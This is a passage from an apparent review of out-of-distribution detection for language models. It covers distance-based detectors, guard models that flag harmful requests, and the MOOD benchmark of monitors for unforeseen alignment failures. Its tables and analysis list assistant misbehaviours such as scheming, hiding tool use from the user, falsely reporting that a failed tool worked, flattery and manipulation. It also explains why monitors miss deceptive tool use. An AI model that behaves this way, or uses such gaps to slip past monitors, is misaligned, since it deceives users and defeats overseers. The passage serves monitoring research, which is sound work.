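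Their method learns several directions $w$ and, for each one, gives more weight to the tokens that point that way. With $w$ = (1, 1), the familiar tokens score 2 and −2. Converting these scores to weights, as a language model converts logits to probabilities, puts 98% of the weight on the token that scores 2, so the weighted average is 1.93. Both unfamiliar tokens score 0, so their average is 0, and the detector can now tell the unfamiliar text from the familiar text. With equal weights for all tokens and enough directions, the method reduces to the ordinary Mahalanobis distance.

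Hofmann and colleagues tested the new method on a summarisation model, with thresholds that accepted 95% of the familiar articles. Across four sets of unfamiliar texts, the ordinary Mahalanobis distance let through an average of 39.7% and the new method 4.7%. On English–French translation, where the inputs are single sentences, the new method let through 70.4% of the unfamiliar texts, compared with 77.1% for the best earlier detector.

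### Cosine distance

The covariance matrix takes a lot of data to estimate. For 4,096 activations it has about 8.4 million distinct entries. Cosine distance avoids this by comparing only the directions of vectors. A common version finds the reference example most similar to the new text and computes

$$s(x) = 1 - \max_i \cos(x, x_i).$$

For vectors of length 1, the cosine distance to the nearest example is half the squared Euclidean distance. Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2023), in *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, compared cosine distance with Mahalanobis distance after fine-tuning LLaMA-7B on one example per class. On 20 Newsgroups, cosine distance had an AUROC of 0.991, while Mahalanobis distance did no better than chance because one example isn't enough to estimate how a class varies.

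They attribute the success of cosine distance to how LLaMA spreads out its vectors. The average cosine between different sentences in a set of customer requests was 0.47 for LLaMA-7B, against 0.999 for RoBERTa, an older and smaller language model. RoBERTa's vectors nearly all pointed the same way, which should leave little for a cosine detector to use. But this explanation is incomplete, because small differences in direction can be enough to separate very different texts. Even before any fine-tuning, RoBERTa's cosine distance separated 20 Newsgroups from other datasets with an AUROC of 0.998.

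### Disagreement between models

An ensemble is a group of models trained separately on the same task, for example with different samples of the data. The models should agree where the data determine the answer and vary more elsewhere, so their disagreement can serve as an OOD score. One such score is the mean of the models' log-likelihoods minus their variance. If three models each assign a text a log-likelihood of −10, the score is −10. If they assign −4, −10 and −16, the mean is the same but the variance is 24, so the score drops to −34 and the text looks less familiar.

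The two reward models that Bai and colleagues trained on separate halves of their data worked in a similar way. Running several large models takes a lot of compute, and models that make the same mistake will agree with each other even though they are wrong. Nalisnick and colleagues also object that nobody has given a rigorous argument for why the score above should measure whether an input belongs to a distribution.

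### How sparse features change between layers

The distances above usually use activations from a single layer. Shaheen and Mendelson instead follow a text through the layers of Gemma 2, a family of open models. They use a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation vector as a much longer list of feature values, nearly all zero. Many features correspond to a recognisable subject, such as business acquisitions.

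At each layer, they average the features over the tokens, discard those that are common in all kinds of text, and keep the ten strongest. They then count how often feature $i$ at one layer occurs with feature $j$ at the next in the reference texts. The estimated probability of the transition is

$$p(j \mid i) = \frac{C(i,j) + \alpha}{N(i) + \alpha D},$$

where $C(i,j)$ is the count for the pair, $N(i)$ is the count for all pairs that start with $i$, $D$ is the number of features, and $\alpha$ is a small number that keeps unseen transitions from having zero probability. A text's score is the average of $-\ln p(j \mid i)$ over its transitions. Suppose that $i$ appears in 100 reference texts, which gives 1,000 pairs, and that $j$ follows in 90 of them. With 16,000 features and $\alpha$ = 0.01, this transition adds 2.6 to the total, and one that never occurred adds 11.7.

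The method needs no fine-tuning of the language model and no outliers, but its results are mixed. The table compares its AUROC with that of the likelihood ratio on Gemma 2 2B:

| Familiar and unfamiliar texts | Feature transitions | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| One news topic and three others (AG News) | 0.88–0.98 | 0.73–0.82 |
| Newsgroup posts and film-review sentences | 0.978 | 0.999 |
| Newsgroup posts and full film reviews | 0.917 | 0.998 |
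| 150 kinds of customer request and others (CLINC150) | 0.739 | 0.866 |

Shaheen and Mendelson attribute the last result to the features being too coarse to separate 150 specific kinds of request. The larger Gemma 2 9B did better than the 2B model there, at 0.836, but worse on all four news topics.

They also present the method as a way to see why a text looks familiar, by listing the feature transitions that contribute most to its score. But for texts with surprisingly low scores, they list the transitions with the highest values of $-\ln p(j \mid i)$. These are the text's least expected transitions and raise its score, so they can't explain why it was low.

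### Exposure to known outliers

A detector can also learn from examples of what it should flag, a technique called outlier exposure. Hofmann and colleagues treat $\exp(-d^2)$ as the probability that a text at distance $d$ is familiar. During training, the loss is $d^2$ for each reference text and $-\ln(1-\exp(-d^2))$ for each outlier. An outlier's loss falls from 2.35 at a squared distance of 0.1 to 0.05 at a squared distance of 3, so training increases the distance of outliers while reducing that of reference texts.

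The outliers are usually a large, varied collection such as web text, but sometimes only a few examples exist. For instance, a factory may have many recordings of healthy machines and hardly any of faulty ones. Bai and colleagues found that even ten examples improved a detector of harmful requests.

The likelihood ratio can also use outliers. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the second model on spam instead of leaving it as pretrained, the AUROC on text messages rose from 0.866 to 1.000. A detector trained this way is close to an ordinary spam classifier, so its AUROC gives little indication of how well it would detect outliers other than spam.

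### What the topic benchmarks measure

Most of these results come from tests that take one dataset as familiar and another as unfamiliar. Liu and colleagues did this with four sizes of LLaMA, before any fine-tuning. They also ran a harder test, in which half of the request types within banking or travel were familiar and the other half were not. The AUROCs for the smallest and largest models were:

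| Familiar texts | Mahalanobis, 7B | Mahalanobis, 65B | Cosine, 7B | Cosine, 65B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences | 0.991 | 0.991 | 0.990 | 0.990 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.997 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| Half of the banking requests | 0.896 | 0.951 | 0.891 | 0.956 |
| Half of the travel requests | 0.895 | 0.959 | 0.887 | 0.976 |

Models of every size separated whole datasets with very little difficulty, but the largest model did best on the harder test. Fine-tuning the 7B model on the familiar banking requests raised its Mahalanobis AUROC from 0.896 to 0.958. A detector with an AUROC near 0.9 can still miss many unfamiliar requests. With a threshold that accepted 95% of the familiar banking requests, the 7B model before fine-tuning also accepted 57% of the unfamiliar ones, and the 65B model accepted 26%.

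These models are now mainly of historical interest, but the tests have a weakness that better models cannot fix, which is that datasets differ in many ways unrelated to safety. The likelihood score with an AUROC of 0.008 would have had one of 0.992 if Zhang and colleagues had reversed it. A detector that did little more than flag short texts could therefore score almost perfectly on that benchmark.

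Dataset labels also don't reliably show which inputs are unfamiliar. When Shaheen and Mendelson used business news as the reference, the technology articles their detector missed included one about Intel's higher profits and one about a computer maker's quarterly loss. Both would be reasonable inputs for an assistant that handles business news, but the benchmark counts the misses as errors.

In other cases, the text comes from a different domain but uses many of the same words as the training data. Ren and colleagues found that none of their detectors could reliably tell legal texts from the data used to train their translation model, with AUROCs between 0.355 and 0.511. Of all the test sets, the legal texts shared the most individual words with the training data.

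A safety failure may occur without a change of topic. For example, a question about the usual dose of a medicine and one about the dose for a patient with kidney disease share a subject, a style and most of their words, but an operator may have checked the assistant's answers only to the first. A bread recipe sent to a bank's assistant, by contrast, is harmless even though it is far from the intended uses.

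## Can such detectors flag harmful requests and unforeseen failures?

OOD detectors can flag some harmful requests and some kinds of misbehaviour that a safety system was not trained on. Because they respond to unfamiliarity, they tend to miss harm that looks ordinary and to flag harmless conversations that look strange.

### An early test on an assistant

In 2022, Bai and colleagues used two sets of conversations with their assistants. In the first, crowdworkers asked for help with ordinary tasks such as editing a document. In the second, the red-team set, they tried to provoke harmful replies, for example by asking for help planning a bank robbery. The researchers fitted their simplified Mahalanobis distance to the model's activations on prompts from the first set alone, then checked whether red-team prompts scored higher.

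Larger models separated the two kinds of prompt better, and the middle layers of the large models worked best. The best layer of the 52-billion-parameter model had an AUROC of about 0.85. When Bai and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the same activations with ten red-team prompts as examples of what to flag, the AUROC rose to 0.94. With ten examples, a model with 13 million parameters reached 0.86, about the same as the model 4,000 times larger had reached without any.

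Bai and colleagues concluded that such techniques can reject most strange and harmful requests. An AUROC of 0.85 supports this only if the operator accepts many false alarms. If the scores of helpfulness and red-team prompts follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of helpfulness prompts would catch about 19% of red-team prompts at an AUROC of 0.85, and about 45% at 0.94.

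The experiment shows that a model's activations can separate much of the red-team data without any examples of harm. But the detector measures distance from the helpfulness data, which is one collection of requests for help, so it can flag harmless prompts that differ from that data and miss harmful ones that resemble it. For example, a request for a friendly email asking customers to confirm their bank details looks like routine office work but could be used for fraud. Bai and colleagues acknowledged that harmful prompts are only one kind of prompt outside the helpfulness data. They saw this as an advantage because the detector does not depend on a particular list of harms, and they accepted weaker performance on harmful requests in exchange.

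### Learning only from safe use

In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly and colleagues apply the same principle with newer tools and make much larger claims for it. Three embedding models, which turn a text into a vector that represents its meaning, process a reference set of safe prompts. The detector then compares each new text with its neighbours. Around each of the $m$ reference texts $x_i$, it draws a ball $B_k(x_i)$ just large enough to hold the $k$ nearest other reference texts. Around the new text $y_j$, it draws a ball $B_k(y_j)$ that holds the $k$ nearest texts from the batch under test. Two of the resulting features are

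$$\text{density}_j = \frac{1}{km}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}\big[y_j \in B_k(x_i)\big], \qquad \text{recall}_j = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}\big[x_i \in B_k(y_j)\big],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. (This "recall" is a feature of one text, unrelated to a detector's recall.) Two simpler features record whether each count is above zero. With three embedding models, every text gets 12 numbers. A statistical model learns which combinations are usual for safe texts and flags the rest.

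Ganguly and colleagues tested two versions of that last step. The table compares DuoGuard with the version that uses a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around the safe examples. DuoGuard is a guard model, a separate classifier that labels text or conversations safe or unsafe. Guard models are usually trained on examples of both.

| Harmful texts | AUROC | Published error rate | DuoGuard's AUROC |
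|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval (offensive posts) | 0.994 | 2.0% | 0.827 |
| Davidson (hate speech) | 0.991 | 3.5% | 0.895 |
| AdvBench | 0.958 | 17.3% | 0.824 |
| JailbreakBench | 0.862 | 45.4% | 0.682 |
| HarmBench | 0.810 | 58.5% | 0.801 |
| MaliciousInstruct | 0.759 | 68.0% | 0.775 |
| BeaverTails | 0.608 | 87.6% | 0.853 |
| XSTest | 0.580 | 87.6% | 0.842 |

The error rates that Ganguly and colleagues report appear to be the share of harmful prompts that the detector misses when it accepts 95% of safe ones. They call these false-positive rates, meaning the share of safe prompts that the detector flags when it catches 95% of harmful ones, but the numbers do not fit that definition. One test used 250 safe prompts and 46 harmful ones, and its rate of 4.35% is 2 out of 46 but matches no whole number out of 250. Another test, on OR-Bench, used 1,500 safe prompts and 600 toxic ones, and its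 rate of 22.17% is 133 out of 600 but matches no whole number out of 1,500.

On that reading, the detector misses only 2% of the offensive posts while flagging 5% of safe prompts. That reading also changes the meaning of the OR-Bench result, which Ganguly and colleagues present as a 75% reduction in needless refusals compared with older OOD methods. The figure seems to count toxic prompts that got through instead.

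The comparison with other tools is also less one-sided than they suggest. On OffensEval, their detector had an error rate of 2.0%, against 51.7% for Perspective API, a commercial moderation service, and 75.2% for DuoGuard. They claim to cut the best competing error rate by a factor of 37, but they calculate this from DuoGuard's rate, not Perspective API's lower one. On another collection of toxic comments, Perspective API had a lower error rate than their detector, 14.1% against 17.2%.

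The detector's accuracy depends partly on the other texts in the batch being tested. Without the features that depend on that batch, its error rate on four benchmarks was between 21% and 35%, compared with 1.6% or less for the full method. Harmful texts in a benchmark can have one another as near neighbours, so their balls are small and contain few reference texts. In real traffic, a rare harmful request would have mostly ordinary requests around it, so its ball would be wider and contain more reference texts. The request would therefore look more typical than it does in the benchmark.

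The results also depend on the embedding models. When Ganguly and colleagues repeated the toxicity tests with larger ones, the error rate on OffensEval rose from 2.0% to about 40%.

### Does a harmful request have to look unusual?

A harmful request can look ordinary, because a person with bad intentions needs an unusual prompt only when a plain one would fail. Ganguly and colleagues argue instead that attacks on an assistant are "by definition" out-of-distribution, because they must deviate from natural language to exploit a model's weaknesses. This is plausible for some jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training, for instance by encoding a request.

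The XSTest result in the last rows of the table is enough to refute the idea that harmful requests are unusual by nature. The harmful prompts in XSTest are mostly short questions in everyday English, and those in MaliciousInstruct are similarly direct. On XSTest, the detector did little better than chance and, going by the apparent definition of error, missed almost nine harmful prompts in ten. DuoGuard, which was trained on examples of harm, did much better. The detector does not always fail on plainly worded requests, since it did better on AdvBench, which also consists of direct requests.

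In one test, a detector separated 46 harmful requests, written as questions from someone studying a subject, from ordinary prompts with an AUROC of 0.98. This seems to support the claim that such detectors can flag harmful requests, but the safe prompts came from a general collection of instructions, so the detector may have responded to the form of the questions instead of their purpose. A harder test would include real students' questions, written in the same way, among the safe prompts.

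Similar doubts apply to the near-perfect results on specialised subjects. The detector's AUROC of 0.995 for violations of rules about code may only reflect an ability to tell programming prompts from general ones. In WildGuardMix, another collection, Ganguly and colleagues counted a prompt as harmful if it was either harmful or written in an adversarial style, so the detector got credit for flagging harmless prompts written in that style.

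The method failed when the two classes had the same form. Ganguly and colleagues took pairs of replies from Bai and colleagues' data and treated the reply people preferred as safe and the rejected one as harmful. Neither their detector nor any other method did much better than chance, an AUROC of 0.5. The embeddings of the two kinds of reply had cosine similarities above 0.95. Ganguly and colleagues blame the reference data, because many of the "safe" replies contain profanity. That is a fair concern when choosing a reference set, but the similarity of the paired replies is probably the more important cause. Their appendix lists the same dataset as a quarter of the safe reference data in the main toxicity tests, where the detector did well.

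### Failures that nobody trained the monitor to see

An assistant can misbehave even when the request is harmless. Developers often use guard models to watch for this, but it is hard to test whether a guard model can recognise an unforeseen failure. Existing guard models were trained on vast collections of known failures, and developers would soon add any newly discovered kind to the next collection.

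In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem by training their own guard models on data that left out seven kinds of failure, then testing the models on those failures. Their benchmark, MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), has 85,164 training conversations based on the prompts of Bai and colleagues. One language model wrote replies with different levels of harmful intent, and another judged how harmful each reply was. The underlying models may have read about the omitted failures in pretraining, but Feng and colleagues argue that guard models learn which behaviour is acceptable mainly from later training.

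The OOD detectors used the conversations labelled safe. One was a language model fine-tuned on them, which scored new conversations by perplexity. The other measured the Mahalanobis distance of the guard model's activations at the last token of the conversation. Feng and colleagues combined the scores as

$$S(x) = S_{\text{guard}}(x) + \lambda\,S_{\text{OOD}}(x),$$

with the largest $\lambda$ that did not reduce recall on familiar kinds of harm. They then set the threshold so that it flagged 1% of familiar safe conversations. The table gives the recall for monitors built on Gemma 2 9B.

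| What the assistant does | Guard model alone | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complies with a jailbreak | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Pretends that a failed or missing tool worked | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Uses a tool against the user and hides it | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Writes insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Schemes in its written reasoning | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
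| Flatters the user at the expense of truth | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Tries to control the user | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Familiar kinds of harm | 90.8% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Published average | 38.8% | 43.1% | 44.8% | 45.7% |

The guard model caught nine in ten familiar harms but far fewer of most new ones. Adding both detectors raised the published average recall, which includes the familiar harms, from 38.8% to 45.7%. Over the seven unforeseen kinds alone, recall rose slightly more, from 31.3% to 39.2%, but the monitor still missed about three in five failures.

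MOOD is a better test than most comparisons of whole datasets. For scheming, flattery and control, the prompts come from the same source as the training prompts, so only the assistant's reply is unusual. Feng and colleagues also checked that the test sets could not be identified by length or reading difficulty. A language model used as a judge found few examples of each failure in the training data, though it flagged 7.8% of the guard model's training conversations as controlling. Feng and colleagues attribute most matches to errors by the judge. If some were real, they would help to explain why the guard model did so well on control.

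The size of the gain depends on the threshold. When the monitor could flag only 0.5% of familiar safe conversations, the best combination added about two percentage points to the guard model's average recall. When it could flag 2%, adding the Mahalanobis distance raised average recall from 44.1% to 56.3%.

Two other approaches did worse. An ensemble of five guard models averaged 37.1%, slightly below a single guard model, because their scores were highly correlated. An instruction-tuned model that rated each conversation against written rules averaged 18.2%. It sometimes gave safe conversations low ratings, so Feng and colleagues had to set a very strict threshold.

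### Why deceptive tool use escapes notice

Feng and colleagues introduce their idea with an example in which an assistant tries to use a tool, gets an error and tells the user that it succeeded. The OOD detector in the example catches the lie that the guard model misses. In their results, however, even the best combination for Gemma 2 9B caught only 2.7% of such conversations.

Perplexity fails here because it averages over the whole conversation. Suppose a conversation has 200 tokens with an average surprise of 2, measured as the negative log-probability. If a false claim of success replaces five ordinary tokens with tokens that have a surprise of 8, the average rises only to 2.15. A flattering reply that replaces 60 tokens with ones that have a surprise of 4 would raise it to 2.6. Feng and colleagues saw this difference when they coloured individual tokens by perplexity. Surprising words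 filled the flattering reply but made up very little of the conversation about the tool.

The Mahalanobis distance has a different weakness: it can only measure differences that are present in the activations. The guard model is trained to separate safe conversations from unsafe ones, using data that contain no lies about tools. This training does little to make the model represent whether a tool returned an error and whether the assistant reported it, so an honest report and a false one may produce almost the same activations.

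Feng and colleagues looked for this collapse in a guard model based on Qwen2.5-32B. Along the main directions of variation, familiar conversations lay close to a single line running from safe to unsafe. The flattering and controlling replies also lay close to it, and the Mahalanobis detector improved their recall relatively little. Conversations with deceptive tool use or insecure code lay further away, and their recall improved by a larger proportion, but only from 0–0.6% to 0.4–3.6%. A conversation can stand out in a plot of a few directions and still score below the most unusual 1% of safe conversations when the detector measures distance across all directions.

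The choice of layer may also matter. The detector in MOOD reads only the final layer, whereas Bai and colleagues got their best results from the middle of the network. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that different kinds of misbehaviour disturb a model's activations at different depths, which also vary between models. Its detector therefore tracks how the activations change from layer to layer and combines all the layers into one Mahalanobis distance. This could catch a signal that fades before the final layer, though it can't recover a distinction that the model never represented.

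### Larger monitors or broader training?

Average recall also rose with the size of the guard model, from 29.3% for Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters to 32.0% at 7 billion and 36.0% at 32 billion. Adding both detectors to the smallest model raised its recall to 36.7%, which supports Feng and colleagues' claim that OOD detection can help more than a twentyfold increase in size.

The Gemma 2 models do not support this claim. With both detectors, the 2-billion-parameter model reached 34.8%, below the 40.4% that the 27-billion-parameter guard model reached alone. The combination also did worse at 27 billion parameters (40.8%) than at 9 billion (45.7%). Feng and colleagues suspect that the largest model needed different training settings. Until someone tests that, only one family of models supports their prediction that the improvement with size will continue in much larger production systems.

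Another alternative is to broaden the training data. Feng and colleagues tested this by training a guard model for each kind of failure on the original data plus the six other kinds. Higher recall alone would not prove that diversity helps, because some test sets resemble each other. For example, training on one form of deceptive tool use helps with the other. The researchers therefore also trained separate guard models, each with one extra kind of failure, and counted a failure as caught if any of the six models trained on other kinds flagged it.

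| Gemma 2 9B | Original training | Any of six separate models | One model trained on all six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 68.6% | 61.2% |
| Failed or missing tools | 0.6% | 28.4% | 30.7% |
| Hidden tool use | 2.8% | 23.5% | 40.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.4% | 1.9% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 58.4% | 81.6% |
| Flattery | 49.9% | 58.8% | 58.2% |
| Control | 82.7% | 90.7% | 88.5% |

A single model trained on all six kinds clearly beat the separate models on scheming and hidden tool use, but did about the same or worse elsewhere. Feng and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't rely on diversity alone. The comparison may understate the value of diversity, because each separate model could wrongly flag 1% of familiar safe conversations, so the six together could flag up to 6%, while the single model could flag only 1%.

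The first and last columns matter more to a developer choosing where to spend effort. Broader training raised average recall on the seven failures from 31.3% to 51.8%, compared with 39.2% for adding both OOD detectors. Much of the gain from broader training came from having related failures in the training data, which a developer would not have for a completely new kind of failure. Neither method helped much on insecure code, the failure least like the others.

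### Twenty conversations in Swahili

To measure false alarms on harmless but unfamiliar conversations, Feng and colleagues machine-translated 500 safe conversations into Swahili. The guard model alone flagged none of them. Adding perplexity raised the share flagged to 10.9%, adding Mahalanobis distance raised it to 98.4%, and adding both raised it to 97.8%. A monitor that uses Mahalanobis distance would therefore flag almost all harmless conversations in Swahili, even though its false-positive rate on familiar conversations was only 1%.

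Feng and colleagues reply that developers can check unfamiliar conversations and add the harmless ones to the reference data. When they gave the Mahalanobis detector just 20 of the harmless Swahili conversations, the share of such conversations it flagged fell from 98.4% to 7.6%, and its average recall on the failures stayed at 44.8%.

So few examples can have such a large effect because the Mahalanobis distance divides by variance. Suppose that Swahili conversations lie a distance $a$ from the others in a direction where the reference data have a variance of $v$. That direction contributes $a^2/v$ to the squared distance. If a small share $f$ of the reference data is Swahili, the variance rises to about $v + fa^2$, and the contribution becomes

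$$\frac{a^2}{v + f a^2} < \frac{1}{f}.$$

With $a$ = 10 and $v$ = 0.01, the contribution starts at 10,000. Adding 20 Swahili conversations to a reference set of 40,000 makes $f$ about 0.0005 and cuts the contribution to about 1,700.

By the same arithmetic, the correction could reduce recall on harmful conversations in Swahili. These also lie far from the English data in that direction, so they become more familiar by the same amount. Feng and colleagues could not detect such a loss because they measured recall only on their original test sets, which contain no harmful Swahili conversations. The guard model's perfect record on harmless Swahili doesn't show that it understands the language, since a guard model that ignored Swahili completely would have the same record.

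Their reply works best for common, recognisable kinds of unfamiliar input that someone can review. A developer who knows that an assistant will serve Swahili speakers can collect examples before release. The correction helps less with rare dialects, new professional jargon or other harmless uses that nobody anticipated, because those users face false alarms until someone notices. Even after the correction, the false-positive rate for Swahili was more than seven times the 1% the developer had chosen.

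Developers can also add confirmed attacks from flagged conversations to the guard model's training data. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) uses a Mahalanobis detector to find unknown jailbreaks and continually trains the guard model on what it finds. Its test of continual learning used 992 attack prompts of ten types, all of which the detector had already identified correctly. The test therefore does not show how the guard model would learn about attacks that the detector misses.

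## Is an unfamiliar input one the assistant will get wrong?

Not necessarily. An assistant can answer an unfamiliar question correctly and a familiar one wrongly, which gives four cases:

| Input | Answer | Example | What a perfect OOD detector does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Right | The year Charles Darwin was born | Accepts it |
| Familiar | Wrong | A claim that people use only 10% of their brains | Accepts it |
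| Unfamiliar | Right | The capital of France, asked in Morse code | Flags it |
| Unfamiliar | Wrong | "All images are copyrighted", as the summary of a CNN article | Flags it |

Developers build out-of-distribution detectors to catch unfamiliar inputs that the assistant gets wrong. A perfect detector would also flag the question in Morse code, but it would not flag the question about the brain, because the subject and the misconception are both common.

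Suppose 100 of 1,000 questions are unfamiliar, and the assistant gets 30% of those wrong and 10% of the others. It makes 120 errors, 30 on unfamiliar questions and 90 on familiar ones. A detector that flags exactly the 100 unfamiliar questions has an AUROC of 1 for unfamiliarity, but it catches only a quarter of the errors, and 70 of the 100 answers it flags are correct. Its AUROC for telling wrong answers from right ones is 0.59. If the assistant instead got 90% of the unfamiliar questions wrong and 1% of the others, the same detector would catch 90 of the 99 errors, with an AUROC of 0.95. The value of an OOD score therefore depends on how much worse the assistant does on unfamiliar inputs, which the detector cannot measure.

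### Does confidence survive a change of data?

An operator would need an alarm less if the assistant's confidence fell whenever it couldn't answer a question correctly. Kadavath and colleagues tested this in 2022 with P(IK), the estimate made from the question alone. They trained their 52-billion-parameter model to make this estimate on trivia, then tested it on arithmetic, story completion, short Python programs and GSM8K's school mathematics problems. They also trained a second version on all of these tasks except GSM8K.

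| Test | AUROC, trained on trivia | Brier score, trained on trivia | AUROC, trained on four tasks | Brier score, trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.151 | 0.873 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.194 | 0.987 | 0.042 |
| Stories | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.853 | 0.108 |
| Programs | 0.687 | 0.164 | 0.881 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.200 | 0.752 | 0.121 |

The version trained on trivia could still partly distinguish questions it would get right from those it would get wrong on every new task, and it did this better on arithmetic than on trivia. Its probabilities were much less reliable. On stories, they were uniformly low, and its Brier score was 0.431, far worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by always giving 50%.

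P(IK) was mostly too low on the new tasks, which is safer than being too high, but the direction of the error can change with the training data. On GSM8K, the version trained on trivia was mostly underconfident, while the version trained on four tasks was overconfident, although its calibration was better overall.

P(IK) did shift in the right direction after some changes to the question. When Kadavath and colleagues added part of a worked solution to a GSM8K problem as a hint, P(IK) generally rose with the hint's length. It was lower for hints that led to a wrong answer than for good hints, and hints from other problems reduced it.

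These results are now mainly of historical interest, but a newer study repeats part of the test. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) used six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, most of them assistants. For each model, they averaged the activations at the end of trivia questions it answered correctly, did the same for questions it got wrong, and took the difference between the two averages as a direction. They used a new question's position along this direction to predict whether the model would answer it correctly. They compared this method with verbalised confidence and with a classifier given only the question's text, converted to a vector by a separate model. The table shows AUROCs averaged over the six models.

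| Test | Direction from trivia | Verbalised confidence | Text classifier from trivia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Countries of cities | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| GSM8K | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.57 |

The text classifier did best on trivia, but the direction did better on the other factual questions. The classifier had probably learned what difficult trivia questions look like, whereas the activations seem to hold some information about what the model knows. However, for the largest model, Llama 3.3 70B, verbalised confidence predicted success on simple arithmetic better than the direction did (0.913 against 0.835).

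Some of the errors that the direction missed were on familiar subjects. Mistral 7B gave A. A. Milne's year of birth as 1892 instead of 1882, and that question scored among the highest of those the model got wrong. An OOD detector would be unlikely to flag a plainly worded question about a famous author.

Despite the near-chance results on GSM8K, activations can hold information about whether a model will answer a mathematics question correctly. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on mathematics and programming questions and obtained AUROCs between 0.64 and 0.91. However, prediction became harder when GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, reasoned for longer. Between its low and high reasoning settings, accuracy on mathematics rose from 86.6% to 92.0%, while the linear probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. A non-linear probe still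 reached 0.76 at the high setting.

Lugoloobi and colleagues also trained probes to predict how difficult students had found each problem. The probes worked about equally well at every reasoning setting, but the model's success became less closely related to that difficulty as it reasoned more. How hard a question looks is therefore a weaker sign of whether an assistant will get it wrong when the assistant reasons at length.

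Both of these newer studies report only discrimination. The closest recent evidence on calibration comes from the RLCR model of Damani and colleagues, which repeated the 2022 pattern. On new tasks, its confidence still largely ranked correct answers above incorrect ones, but the level of confidence became an unreliable guide to its accuracy.

### A reward model in four languages

Reward models have the same problem because reinforcement learning keeps producing replies unlike those in their training data. LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, tested an open reward model on pairs of English summaries. They then translated the prompts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German, and averaged the results over the three languages.

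| Prompt | Summaries | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 0.145 |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 0.108 |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 0.200 |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 0.198 |

Translating the prompts reduced accuracy by only two points and improved calibration, so if a detector flagged every translated prompt, most of the judgments it flagged would be correct. Translating the summaries reduced accuracy more and made calibration worse.

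In a second test, LeVine and colleagues inserted, deleted or replaced words at random. When they changed a few words in the summaries, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the reward model became overconfident. When they changed many, confidence fell too, and the model was better calibrated than on the original text. But a model can be well calibrated on heavily altered text by guessing, so good calibration there is weak evidence that it can be trusted. LeVine and colleagues also note that the original preference may no longer hold for such text.

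They tried to detect the shifts with the energy score, which uses the reward model's scores $r_0$ and $r_1$ for the two replies:

$$E = -\ln\left(e^{r_0} + e^{r_1}\right)$$

Higher energy counts as less familiar. Scores of 2 and 1 give the same 73% confidence as scores of −2 and −3, but the first pair has an energy of −2.3 and the second has 1.7. The AUROC was 0.63 for translated prompts, 0.73 for translated summaries and 0.77 when both were translated. A likely weakness is that training on comparisons depends only on the difference between two scores, so it does not tie low scores to unfamiliar text. Two bad replies in ordinary English could also have low scores.

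This experiment, too, is mainly of historical interest, because it covers one small reward model and one summarisation dataset. But it shows that the size of a shift is a poor guide to how much it harms calibration, which was worse on summaries with a few changed words than on unreadable ones.

### Combining confidence with an OOD score

If confidence is less reliable on unfamiliar inputs, adding an OOD score might help. Ren and colleagues tested this in 2022 on their summarisation and translation models. They measured quality with crowdworker ratings from 1 to 5 for the summaries and an automatic metric, BLEURT, for the translations. They then compared each score with quality using Kendall's τ. Ignoring ties, this is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship.

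The rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between low perplexity and human ratings was 0.256 on BBC articles like those in the training data, but only 0.068 on casual conversations. Ren and colleagues then ranked every output by perplexity and by relative Mahalanobis distance, converted both ranks to percentiles and added the percentiles. They measured distance on the output for summaries and on the input for translations.

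| Score | Summaries, familiar texts | Summaries, all texts | Translations, familiar texts | Translations, all texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.256 | 0.300 | 0.309 | 0.286 |
| OOD score | 0.053 | 0.385 | 0.147 | 0.195 |
| Both | 0.250 | 0.415 | 0.321 | 0.361 |

The combination was the best of these scores on the mixed texts. For summaries of familiar articles, though, the OOD score was almost unrelated to quality, and the combination did no better than perplexity. Much of the combination's value on the mixed texts therefore probably came from separating the kinds of text the model handled well from the kinds it handled badly.

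Ren and colleagues used the combined score for what they call selective generation, in which the system withholds the outputs it ranks lowest. The system first withheld summaries of casual conversations and Reddit stories, and it withheld almost no summaries of BBC and CNN articles until it had removed about 30% of all summaries. For both summarization and translation, the combined score gave the best average quality at almost every share of outputs withheld. On translation, the OOD score alone beat perplexity only when the system withheld more than about 65% of the outputs.

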